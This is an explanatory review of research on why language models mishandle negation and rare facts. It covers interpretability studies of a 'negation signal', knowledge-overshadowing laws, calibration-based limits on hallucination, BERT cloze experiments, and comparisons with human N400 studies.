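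Adding this direction while Llama-3.1-8B translated affirmative English sentences made 94.9% of the translations negated. Subtracting it removed the negation from 91.0% of negated sentences. Random directions typically had no such effect. A direction taken from English sentences also worked, with varying success, on French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences, so the models seem to represent negation similarly across languages.

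To translate a negated sentence, a model only has to carry "not" into the translation, without recalling a fact or finding an alternative answer. Yoon and colleagues tested four of the same models on negated questions and found that they often repeated their answers to the original questions. Since these models can translate "not", their errors probably arise when they have to combine negation with recalling a fact.

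In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues used made-up words so that models could not rely on stored facts. They found components at layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and changing these components could reverse the model's logical conclusion. GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model from 2019, did little better than chance on their tests. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) found heads in that model that affect its response to negation, mostly in layers 4 to 6. But switching these heads off raised the measured sensitivity to negation on one dataset and lowered it on the other, so the experiment does not show that they process negation correctly.

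### The negation signal

Yoon and colleagues studied assistants, using questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which "Paris" is an acceptable answer. They began with questions on which the models had successfully changed their answer. They did most of the analysis on Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google.

First they swapped activations between a question and its negated version, one route through the network at a time. The effect of "not" reached the last token, where the model forms its answer, mainly through other words, and the direct route had little effect. In layers 8 to 11 the effect passed to words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". In layers 22 to 25 it passed from these and other words to the last token. *How Language Models Compute Negation* reports a similar sequence in Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models, which first combine "not" with information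 about the relation and later attend less to the subject.

The word "not" changed the activations at the last token of the question in much the same way whatever the answer was. The average similarity between the change for one question and the average change was 0.853, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yoon and colleagues call this shared change the *negation signal*. When they subtracted it at layer 24, Gemma gave its original answer to 41.8% of negated questions, up from 4.6%.

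Because the signal is similar for questions with different answers, it cannot by itself specify the alternative. According to Yoon and colleagues, later components produce the alternative through three changes:

- **Weaker retrieval.** Some attention heads normally use the word "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid". Under negation they give "Spain" less weight. In one head, the weight on such words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model answered successfully.
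- **Support for the category.** Other heads give more weight to words such as "the capital of", which promotes city names in general.
- **A favoured alternative.** Some neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward layers, promote particular answers within the category, such as "Paris". They tend to promote the same few answers whichever one the question rules out.

The researchers tested this by resetting five heads and 256 neurons to the values they had without "not". This moved Gemma's preference 35.2% of the way back to the original answer, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen components. The selected components therefore account for a substantial part of the effect, but far from all of it.

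"Not" seems to favour the alternative mainly by suppressing the original answer. When the researchers doubled the change that "not" produced in the 256 neurons, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26, while that of the alternative also fell, but only by 1.06.

The negation signal is also less clear in other models, so the account fits Gemma best. Subtracting the signal at layer 24 raised the share of original answers only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B. It had no effect at that layer in Llama-3.1-8B, where the largest effect came at a much earlier layer.

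### Why suppression fails against a strong answer

Suppose that "not" shifts the difference between the logits of the original answer and an alternative by 5 in favour of the alternative. The model changes its answer if the original led by 3, but repeats it if the original led by 8. The same correction can therefore succeed or fail depending on how strongly the model favoured the original answer. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

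The correction was also weaker in the failures. When Gemma succeeded, the head's weight on the subject fell to 8.6%. When Gemma repeated its answer, the weight fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. The researchers doubled the change in the 256 neurons on 606 questions where Gemma had repeated itself, and the share of repeated answers fell from 100% to 58.6%. In many of these failures, then, the mechanism was active but too weak.

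Blocking the information that five of the retrieval heads took from the subject was much less effective and left 94.9% of the answers unchanged. Yoon and colleagues also did not find that these heads supported the original answer more strongly in the failures. The difference was too small to be conclusive in three of four models, and the support was weaker in Gemma 3-4B. Confident answers are harder to suppress, but the experiments do not establish that stronger retrieval of the fact is the reason.

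A model's default answer to negated questions can also be the answer it should avoid. If a model tends to answer "Paris" when asked which city is not the capital of a given country, it will tend to be right about Spain and wrong about France. For France, some components suppress "Paris" while others promote it. In nearly all the combinations of model and benchmark that Yoon and colleagues examined, models changed their answer less often when that answer was also their default.

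Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found a similar effect with instructions. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The model still used the word in 5% of its responses when the word's probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%.

The strength of the original answer only partly explains the failures. Among words with a probability of at least 80%, those in the cases where the model obeyed the instruction had started out almost as probable as those in the cases where it failed. The instruction lowered the probability by an average of 90 percentage points when the model obeyed and 19 when it failed. Some of that gap follows from the definition of failure, since a word that appears is likely to have kept a high probability.

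Naming a word may make it more likely, as the stray "Talk?" did for BERT. In Rana's experiment, the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report that "do not mention X" made X more likely in most of the nine open models they tested, and they trace the effect to a small number of heads in the middle layers. Their main measure compares a recent instruction with one followed by a long stretch of other text, so some of the effect may come from the word having appeared recently. Niu and colleagues found that a recent appearance raises a word's probability even without an instruction.

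### Comparing the two accounts

Zhou and colleagues attribute negation failures to a separate process that overrides a correct one. Yoon and colleagues find a weakness in the correction, which may be too small or favour the answer the question excludes. They also give suppression a larger role.

The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. A model can represent "not a gas" through the concepts "solid" and "liquid", but "not the capital of Spain" has no such counterpart, because almost any other city will do. A model could therefore rely on construction for the prompts of Zhou and colleagues, and on suppression and a favourite answer for those of Yoon and colleagues. The groups also tested different kinds of models, one using base models and the other assistants. Both studied Llama-3.1-8B, and both sets of results place an important step at around the 14th of its 32 layers.

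One finding by Yoon and colleagues counts against the simple view that the model knows the answer and fails to use it. A person can answer "What is not the capital of Spain?" by recalling Madrid and naming somewhere else. The models instead reduced their retrieval of "Madrid" and promoted a city they favoured anyway. A model can therefore answer "Paris" correctly without using the fact that Madrid is the capital. If models used that fact to exclude Madrid, greater confidence in "Madrid" should make the negated question easier, but they were more likely to repeat an answer the more confident they had been in it.

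This leaves part of the view intact. The models have the fact, at least by LAMA's standard, because they answer the affirmative question correctly, and their translations show that they also register "not". There is less support for the claim that they combine the two into a correct answer, which late layers then override. Zhou and colleagues have some evidence of this for categories such as gases and amphibians, but it may not extend to facts about particular people and places.

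A test could separate the accounts by using questions that exclude the answer the model tends to give, such as "What is not the capital of France?" for a model that tends to answer "Paris". Researchers would restrict late attention as Zhou and colleagues did, and keep only the questions whose affirmative version the model still answers correctly under the restriction. Otherwise, the model might avoid "Paris" only because it could no longer retrieve it. If the late layers override a correct result, the restricted model should name another city. If the correction itself is faulty, it should still answer "Paris".

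## The view that false generalisation is the cost of learning from text

The experiments on late attention and the negation signal show how a trained model arrives at a wrong answer, but they don't explain why training produces such a model. One explanation is that these errors come with generalisation. A useful model has to apply patterns to cases missing from its training text, and a pattern that usually holds will be wrong for some of them.

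Suppose that a pattern holds in 90% of cases. A model that has no information about a new case does best to follow the pattern, but it will then be wrong about the exceptions, even if every sentence in its training text was true. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, made the stronger claim that common patterns also displace facts that the training text contains. In 2025, largely the same group proposed a law to predict how often this happens.

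### Measuring overshadowing

To measure knowledge overshadowing, Zhang and colleagues compare common statements with rare ones that differ from them only in a short distinguishing part. They define three quantities:

- **Relative popularity:** P = m / n, where m is the number of common statements in the training data and n is the number of rare ones.
- **Relative length:** L = (tokens in the shared part + tokens in the distinguishing part) / (tokens in the distinguishing part).
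- **Relative hallucination rate:** R = HR / RR. The recall rate, RR, is the probability that the model gives the common answer to the common question, where it is right. The hallucination rate, HR, is the probability that it gives the same answer to the rare question, where it is wrong.

In "A famous singer in North Korea is ___", the distinguishing part is "singer". The shared part, "A famous … in North Korea is", has six words. If each word counts as one token, L = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7.

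Invented numbers can illustrate the other two quantities, P and R. If the training text contained 50 statements about a famous leader in North Korea for each one about a famous singer, P would be 50. If the model answered "Kim Jong Un" to 90% of the questions about a leader and 45% of those about a singer, R would be 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. R is 0 if the model never gives the common answer to the rare question, and 1 if it gives that answer equally often to both questions.

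R excludes all other errors. For example, R would not rise if a model wrongly named a Norwegian politician as the singer.

### The log-linear law

Zhang and colleagues found that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of P, of L and of S, the number of weights in the model:

- R(P) = α log(P / P_c)
- R(L) = β log(L / L_c)
- R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

Each equation holds when the other two quantities stay fixed. The Greek letters set the slopes, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the values at which the lines reach zero. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 5 to 10 common statements per rare one raises R as much as going from 50 to 100.

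They built their training data from random tokens, because nobody can count every way ordinary text expresses a fact. They varied P from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100, and kept each at 5 when testing other variables. The models had between 160 million and 13 billion weights.

They also tried to show the effect of length in a finished chatbot. They asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, how likely a dead cat in Schrödinger's box was to be alive when someone opened it, and it answered 0%. They then used a longer description of the box, which still listed a dead cat but made the word "dead" a smaller part of the question. This time GPT-4o answered 50%, which is the answer to the familiar version with a living cat. This is a single example, so it illustrates the law without testing it.

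A better test used the law to make predictions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models (trained them further) on invented facts in ordinary English. The questions covered times, places, gender, negation, arithmetic, logic and altered proverbs. The law they had fitted to random tokens predicted the new rates with an average relative error of 8.0%. If the true rate was 70%, an error of that size would be 5.6 percentage points. However, each kind of question had only ten groups of facts, and so about ten rare statements, at each value of P.

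The 2024 paper has detailed results for random-token facts. The table gives R in per cent.

| Model | Weights | P = 10 | P = 25 | P = 50 | P = 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 57.4 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
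| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 72.5 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 76.6 | 85.2 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 88.8 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 74.3 | 88.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 90.6 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 90.3 |

R rises with P in every row, but the shape of the rise varies. Llama-2's results are close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Those of the Pythia model with 1 billion weights are not, because its R rose by 41 points between P = 10 and P = 25 but by only 19 between P = 25 and P = 100, although the second step is larger on that scale. Nor can the line continue indefinitely, since extending Llama-2's to P = 1,000 would give an R of about 120%, which is impossible for a model that has learned the common facts. The law is therefore a fair summary over a limited range, and the finding that popularity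 increases overshadowing is more secure than the exact formula.

### Do larger models overshadow more?

Surprisingly, R increases with model size under the law. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models compress their training data more efficiently, which merges rare facts into common ones.

The table gives this claim only limited support. The two 7-billion-weight models have the highest averages, but they belong to different families from the smaller models. Pythia is the only family in the table with several sizes, and its largest model averaged just 4.8 points more than one about a seventeenth its size. The smallest Pythia model had a higher R than the largest at P = 50 and P = 100. Phi-2 has as many weights as the largest Pythia model and averaged 6.6 points more, so family made more difference here than size did within Pythia.

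The 2024 experiments fine-tuned existing models, which had already learned from different texts. In 2025, the group reported training every model from scratch, which would remove this difference. However, the appendix still describes Llama-2-7B's training on the synthetic data as fine-tuning.

The result also depends on when training stops. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained four Pythia models from scratch on similar random-token data and measured R after each pass through it. In many of their settings, R approached 100% early in training and eventually fell to 0%. Larger models began to overshadow sooner but recovered faster. A larger model could therefore look worse than a smaller one early in training and better later.

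Larger models also recall rare facts better in ordinary use. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the results from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, they fitted this formula:

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ W + 0.46 log₁₀ T − 5.19)

Here W is the number of weights in billions, T is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) keeps the score between 0 and 1. For a topic with 1.2 million works, the formula gives 0.26 for a model with 8 billion weights and 0.81 for one with 405 billion. For a topic with 32 works, it gives 0.04 and 0.35 for the same models. The larger model scores higher on both topics, but both models score much lower on the rare one. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores, so these are only rough predictions.

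The larger models also correctly recalled less-cited papers. The references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-weight version. Smith and colleagues did not test rare facts against common ones with nearly the same wording, so a larger model could still be more prone to overshadowing in that situation. But their results are evidence against the general claim that larger models are worse at rare facts.

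### Does generalisation cause the errors?

Zhang and colleagues call overshadowing a case of over-generalisation, and their 2024 paper supports this with two measurements. First, R rose and fell with the *gradient signal-to-noise ratio*, which measures how consistently different training examples push the weights in the same direction. Researchers take a high ratio as a sign that a model will generalise well. Second, R increased when they strengthened *weight decay*, a training setting that keeps the weights small and usually improves generalisation.

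Both results fit the explanation, but each also has a simpler one. If 100 examples have one answer and a single example has another, most of them will push the weights in the same direction anyway. Weight decay can also make an isolated fact harder to memorise. In either case, R could rise because the model failed to learn the exception, whether or not it generalised better.

They also derived a mathematical limit on the model's error for new statements from the common group. In outline:

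error on new common statements ≲ error in training + 2μC + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

C measures the model's capacity to fit random noise, μ shrinks as L grows, and δ is the allowed chance that the limit fails. With δ at 5%, the last term is 0.39 for 10 common statements and 0.12 for 100. The limit therefore tightens as the number of common statements or the length of the shared wording increases, and R rises under the same conditions.

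This shows that the common pattern becomes easier to generalise, but not that the model must learn the rare fact less well, because the formula doesn't include the error on the rare group. The limit also doesn't explain the claim about model size. Larger models can usually fit more noise, which would make C larger and the limit looser.

Random tokens are useful for counting, but they remove the clues that make a real exception easier to learn. The shared tokens nearly always lead to the common answer, and the model has to memorise the one combination that has a different answer. In ordinary text, the word "singer" appears in many other sentences, from which a model can learn that the answer should be a musician. The synthetic experiments show that true training statements can produce overshadowing, but they are much weaker evidence about how often it occurs in models trained on ordinary text.

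The recovery that Huang and colleagues observed also suggests that overshadowing can be temporary. Early in training, common statements account for most of the error, so training mainly reduces the error on those. Once the model has learned them, rare statements account for more of the remaining error, and the model begins to learn them too. Recovery took longer with more data, which contained more rare facts.

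Huang and colleagues suggest that large language models remain in the overshadowed stage for many facts because their training text is so large and varied, but they did not test this directly. It is unclear why their models recovered while those of Zhang and colleagues still had high rates after 40 passes through the data. Both groups used the same learning rate and batch size for the Pythia models, so those settings don't explain the difference.

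A further experiment connects overshadowing to the view that models store facts that they don't use. Huang and colleagues took a fine-tuned Pythia model that gave the common answer to a rare question and removed some of the connections between its components. The reduced model gave the rare answer, which suggests that the full model had stored it. They give one example, and they chose which connections to keep by how well the network favoured the rare answer, so the method may not work in general.

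### "Not" as an overshadowed word

Overshadowing could also explain negation failures. A negated question differs from the affirmative one only by the word "not", so L can be high. P can be high too, because any particular fact is rarely negated. For example, L is 8 in "The theory of relativity was not developed by ___" if each word counts as one token.

The 2024 paper tested this by fine-tuning models on invented pairs. In one pair, the answer to "who is a renowned physicist until 20?" was Karen Thompson, and the answer to the same question with "not" was Jessica Hernandez. The models saw between 10 and 100 affirmative examples for each negated one. The table compares R, in per cent, for negation and three other kinds of question.

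| Question | Model | P = 10 | P = 25 | P = 50 | P = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of an event | Llama-2-7B | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Time of an event | Mistral-7B | 36.6 | 43.0 | 55.2 | 59.4 |
| Place of an event | Llama-2-7B | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Place of an event | Mistral-7B | 49.8 | 53.6 | 56.4 | 70.5 |
| Gender of a person | Llama-2-7B | 57.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 | 68.2 |
| Gender of a person | Mistral-7B | 50.6 | 55.1 | 64.4 | 75.3 |
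| Negation | Llama-2-7B | 72.7 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Negation | Mistral-7B | 73.6 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 88.3 |

Negation had the highest rates at every value of P. Since P was the same across the tasks, frequency in the fine-tuning data can't explain the difference. The length of the distinguishing part of the question might, since it is a single word in a negated question but the whole description of the event in a question about where an event took place. This is an inference, because the tasks also differ in other ways, and the models may already have responded weakly to "not" after their original training.

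The test also differs from ordinary negation because no model could infer "Jessica Hernandez" from the meaning of "not", so the model had to memorise the name. However, R counts only the cases in which the model answered "Karen Thompson", the one name that "not" rules out.

The evidence from models without this fine-tuning consists of individual examples. OLMo is an open model whose training text is public. When the researchers asked it who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it answered Albert Einstein. They counted 11,365 affirmative mentions in the training text and 7,265 negated ones, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. If those counts are a fair measure of P, popularity alone can hardly explain the error.

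A model can also meet the negated condition in a question but miss the positive one. When asked for authors who were nominated for the Nobel Prize but did not win it, a GPT-3.5 model listed Emily Dickinson. She did not win, but she was never nominated either, since she died before the prize existed.

For an affirmative and negated pair, R is the inverse of the negation ratio that Zhang, Li and Wu used. BERT-large's ratios for "fly" and "Plato" were below 1, so R is above 1 for both. Overshadowing can explain why "not" has too little effect, but not why adding it made the wrong answer more likely.

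A strict version of the account also conflicts with the experiments on sensitivity. Under the 2024 definition, a condition is overshadowed only if removing it leaves the model's predictions nearly the same, but Zhou and colleagues found that "not" moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of their pairs. A weaker version, in which a strongly learned answer outweighs "not", fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that models more often repeat their confident answers. Their result does not show whether those answers were strong because the training text repeated them.

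### Errors without a pattern

Overshadowing requires a pattern that points to a particular wrong answer. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) showed that training a model to predict text produces errors on these facts for a different reason.

The argument begins with a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. If many facts in a large sample of text appear only once, there are probably many more that the sample doesn't contain. Alan Turing's estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new is the share of the sample made up of facts seen exactly once.

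A well-trained base model should be *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match the frequencies in real text. It should therefore produce statements about unfamiliar facts roughly as often as real text does. But it cannot distinguish the true statements from the false ones. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all the model's guesses about unfamiliar birthdays will be false.

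Kalai and colleagues extended this argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They define the *singleton rate* as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the data contains ten sentences that each state someone's birthday. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two give the birthdays of two different people mentioned nowhere else. The singleton rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%, so a calibrated base model should give false birthdays about 20% of the time.

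Ten examples are too few for a guarantee. With N training examples, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than:

singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.9%. With a million examples it is only 7.7%, because the third term is larger. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about 20% in this example, so with enough data the guaranteed minimum is close to the highest possible.

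A language model could avoid these errors by answering only the questions it has data for and saying "I don't know" to the rest. But it would then be a poor imitation of its training text, in which people usually state birthdays with confidence. The result therefore applies to base models, and post-training can reduce the errors by making the model less calibrated.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction with small models. They trained bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, on lists giving a film's actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0 to 50%. They also fine-tuned older language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies, and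 these models made more errors when more of the biographies appeared only once.

The bigram experiment supports the link between rare facts and errors, but not all of the errors were guesses about facts the models had never seen. A bigram model can join a real director to the wrong year, even if the training data contains the correct combination, because it no longer has access to the title. The sample size was also fixed, so data with more repetition contained fewer different films to confuse.

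In another experiment, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last stage of training. The smallest T5 model then produced about 40% fewer false statements when writing freely, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. It wrote more often about the facts it had learned well, but had not learned many more facts. In the left-to-right GPT-2 models, however, repetition at the end increased errors, and repetition at the start reduced them by only 8 to 10%.

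Overshadowing is a different problem because the training text contains the rare fact, and may even repeat it. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make errors on facts that appear more than once, or on those that follow rules, such as arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues attribute some such errors to a poor model. Their example is an old type of model that predicts each word from the two before it. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind", it can use only "out of", not "She", so it will be wrong at least half the time across this sentence and its counterpart beginning with "He".

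Negation failures are more like this case than like the birthdays. The training text repeats common facts many times, and "not" changes their truth according to a rule, so the model does not have to guess at missing information. A model that has never read about an exception, such as a Petkov born in Canada, may have to get it wrong. If the training text states the exception, or the sentence contains "not", no theorem makes the error unavoidable, and a better model or longer training could remove it.

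## Whether a negated question has a right answer

Language models predict likely text, and people do write "Birds cannot fly", even though it is false of birds in general and the explanations so far all treat it as an error. Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, give several examples. Someone watching ostriches may use it as shorthand for "these birds cannot fly", a multiple-choice exam may include it, and a speaker may use it to mock another person's claim. They suggest that people may have more occasions to say this than to say "Birds cannot breastfeed", which is true. If so, a model that predicts text well could give a false completion a higher probability than a true one without misinterpreting "not".

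A model's first answer can also be misleading because "not" allows many true completions. Suppose a model completing "The capital of France is not ___" gives "Paris" a probability of 5% and divides the other 95% equally among 1,000 true completions, such as "Lyon" and "cheap". Each true completion gets 0.095%, so the model's first answer is "Paris", even though the true completions are far more probable in total. But this cannot explain BERT-large's most confident errors. It gave "dog" a probability of 82% in "A beagle is not a type of ___", which left at most 18% for all the true completions together.

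### Robins and trees

In *What BERT is not*, the linguist Allyson Ettinger avoided the problem of too many true completions by comparing only two. She paired each of 18 nouns with a matching and a mismatching category, as in "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is a tree", then added "not" to make negated versions, for a total of 72 sentences. Both BERT-base and BERT-large gave the true completion the higher probability for every affirmative sentence and for none of the negated ones.

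BERT clearly associated the nouns with their categories. Its five most likely completions of the affirmative sentences always included the right category. When the category was not first, the noun itself was, as in "A daisy is a daisy". But BERT-large's top completions of "A robin is not a ___" were "robin" and "bird".

Comparing two completions does not remove the other problem, because people rarely have a reason to write that a robin is not a tree. Ettinger therefore added 16 items from a study of human readers, some natural, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", and some less natural, such as "Vitamins and proteins aren't very bad". BERT-large gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one for all the natural negated sentences and none of the less natural ones. BERT-base did so for 87.5% of the natural sentences and none of the others.

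Ettinger attributes the improvement to the training text, which probably contains more statements like the natural ones. Other results support this. BERT-large did worse on the natural affirmative sentences, at 75%, than on the negated ones, which would be odd if it were using the meaning of "not". It also gave "nice", "good" and "romantic" as completions for both "A fast food dinner on a first date is very ___" and the same sentence with "isn't". With so few items, the scores show that wording matters a great deal, but not that BERT understands natural negation.

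### How people read an unnatural "not"

People also have trouble with sentences about robins and trees. Ettinger took her nouns from *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification* (Fischler, Bloom and colleagues, 1983). Participants read sentences such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle" and pressed a button to mark each true or false, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The researchers examined a response now known as the *N400*, a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits its context badly.

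False endings produced the more negative voltage in affirmative sentences, but true endings did in negated sentences. The early response therefore depended on whether the two nouns matched, not on whether the sentence was true. Fischler and colleagues concluded that readers first understand the statement without "not" and only then negate it.

Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that the odd sentences were responsible. They used 240 sets of sentences, which other readers had rated for truth and naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. True negated sentences like "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" averaged 3.9 for naturalness, while sentences like "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" averaged 1.9.

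In the natural sentences, false words produced a larger N400 than true ones, with or without "not". In the unnatural negated sentences, true and false words produced similar responses, so the effect that Fischler and colleagues had found disappeared but did not reverse. Nieuwland and Kuperberg explain this by saying that people expect a speaker to be informative as well as truthful. After "Bulletproof vests aren't very", readers expect a word such as "comfortable" or "cheap", so "dangerous" surprises them even though it is true.

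Later evidence is mixed. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* (Haase, Spychalska and Werning, 2019) used closely related alternatives, as in "George Clooney is not a singer" and "George Clooney is not an actor". False words still did not produce a larger N400 in the negated sentences. *Informative Use of Negation* reports that "not" had no effect on the N400 even when it helped participants work out the meaning of a new word.

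Negation also remains difficult when the answer is predictable. Rück, Dudschig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks*, showed people two shapes, such as a blue circle and a red square, and asked them to complete "The circle is not ___". On the items chosen for the main experiment, 83.5% gave the expected word, close to the 88.5% for affirmative sentences. A negated cloze question can therefore have one obvious answer if the context leaves only one alternative. But a second group, judging whether complete sentences about such pictures were true, still made more mistakes on true negated sentences than on false ones.

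The human results make BERT's errors less surprising but do not excuse them. The N400 is an early reaction, and people can still reach the right judgement afterwards. Readers who found sentences like the one about bulletproof vests unnatural still rated them 4.8 out of 5 for truth on average. BERT's probabilities are its final output, and in Ettinger's test they were higher for the false sentence every time.

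### Sensible answers and true repetitions

Some of BERT's answers to negated LAMA questions were reasonable. Besides "listed" and "known" for the capitals, Kassner and Schütze mention that BERT sometimes completed "X was not born in ___" with a country instead of a city. They consider this natural, because naming a country rules out more places than naming a city. BERT-large also completed "Lexus is not owned by ___" with "Ferrari", "Fiat" and "BMW", and all three statements are true.

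Another weakness of their overlap measure is that it counts every repeated answer as a failure, even if the first answer was wrong. If BERT wrongly predicts that someone was born in London and predicts "London" again under negation, the second sentence is true. BERT-base repeated its first answer on 36 to 59% of the T-REx questions, depending on the type of relation, but Hosseini and colleagues found that it gave an answer that the negation rules out on only 21.4%.

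The lower figure is still serious, because BERT-base had recalled only about 29% of the facts to begin with. If all its false answers under negation concerned those facts, it repeated nearly three-quarters of them.

### Adding a sentence of context

Gubelmann and Handschuh argue that BERT's trouble with "Birds cannot ___" comes from missing context rather than the negation. To test this, they put the relevant information in the text, as in "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ___." Nearly any verb except "sail" would fit, so repeating it is clearly wrong. To make repetition more likely, they chose verbs that the model had predicted for a person with that name and profession.

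Their best model was a version of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that follows BERT's design, with further training on 315,000 Wikipedia sentences. It repeated the verb in about 8% of the negated cases and 52% of the affirmative ones, where repetition is acceptable. When the second sentence was about a different person, who might well like sailing, the RoBERTa models repeated the verb about 86% of the time. Gubelmann and Handschuh conclude that their best model understands negation, and that the apparent failures to handle "not" in earlier tests were due to a lack of context.

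The 8% is an average over likely and less likely verbs, and the rate was almost 14% for the verb that the model had ranked first. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) show in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* that the comparison between affirmative and negated sentences was also uneven. The affirmative version said that Jessica "tries to sail as often as possible", so the two versions differed in more than "not". Small words also changed the results. BERT-large repeated the excluded verb in 3.3% of cases when the second sentence began "She likes to", but in 96.3% when it began "She really does like to". If a model would not have repeated the verb in the affirmative version, not repeating it in the negated version shows very little.

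Kletz and colleagues designed a stricter test. They began with sentences such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___" and kept only cases where the model answered "smoke". They then changed one or both sentences and counted how often its first answer changed. A model that handles "not" correctly should often change its answer when one sentence is negated, but rarely when both are, because "smoke" then fits again. It should also rarely change its answer when the only new word is "very". The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

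| Change | Desired result | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She **isn't** happy to ___" | high | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| "who **doesn't** like to smoke" | high | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| Both sentences negated | low | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "She is **very** happy to ___" | low | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

BERT-base barely responded to "not" and responded more to "very". BERT-large's figure for "isn't" was higher, at 44.7%, but its figure for "very" was almost the same, at 42.9%. Context therefore did not correct BERT's failures, and Gubelmann and Handschuh's explanation does not account for them.

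RoBERTa-large did much better without training on negation beyond its original training text. In a further check, "doesn't like" changed its answer in 64.1% of cases when both sentences named the same person, but in only 1.9 to 10.8% when they named different people, so the model was connecting the negation with the right person. It still gave the excluded verb in 17 to 35% of cases with one negation, and it changed its answer too often when both sentences were negated.

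These tests measure whether a model can use "not" when the prompt contains the relevant information. They provide little evidence about stored facts, because the model doesn't have to recall anything about Jessica.

### What each format can show

| Format | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open blank | "The capital of Spain is not ___" | Whether the model still produces the excluded answer | Whether a different answer has anything to do with "not", since almost any word is true |
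| Forced choice | "A robin is not a ___": "bird" or "tree" | Whether "not" changes the preference between two answers | Whether the preference reflects meaning or only what people tend to write |
| True/false judgement | "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" | Whether the model can judge a complete statement | Whether it would use that judgement when producing an answer |
| Request for something that is not | "What is not the capital of Spain?" | Whether the model avoids the excluded answer when asked to | Whether it knows which answer is excluded |

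A true/false judgement comes closest to asking about truth, but the result can depend on the words used for the answer. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports how well models judged correctness when different words stood for "correct". On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.48 when "No" meant correct and 0.75 when "0" did. The larger Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.80 and 0.84. A low score may therefore mean that the model had trouble using "No" to mean "correct" rather than that it misjudged the statement.

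*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that the wording of a negated question can also encourage a model to agree with the questioner. People hear "Is it not correct that Madrid is the capital?" as an invitation to say yes. The paper uses "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" to keep the two versions neutral.

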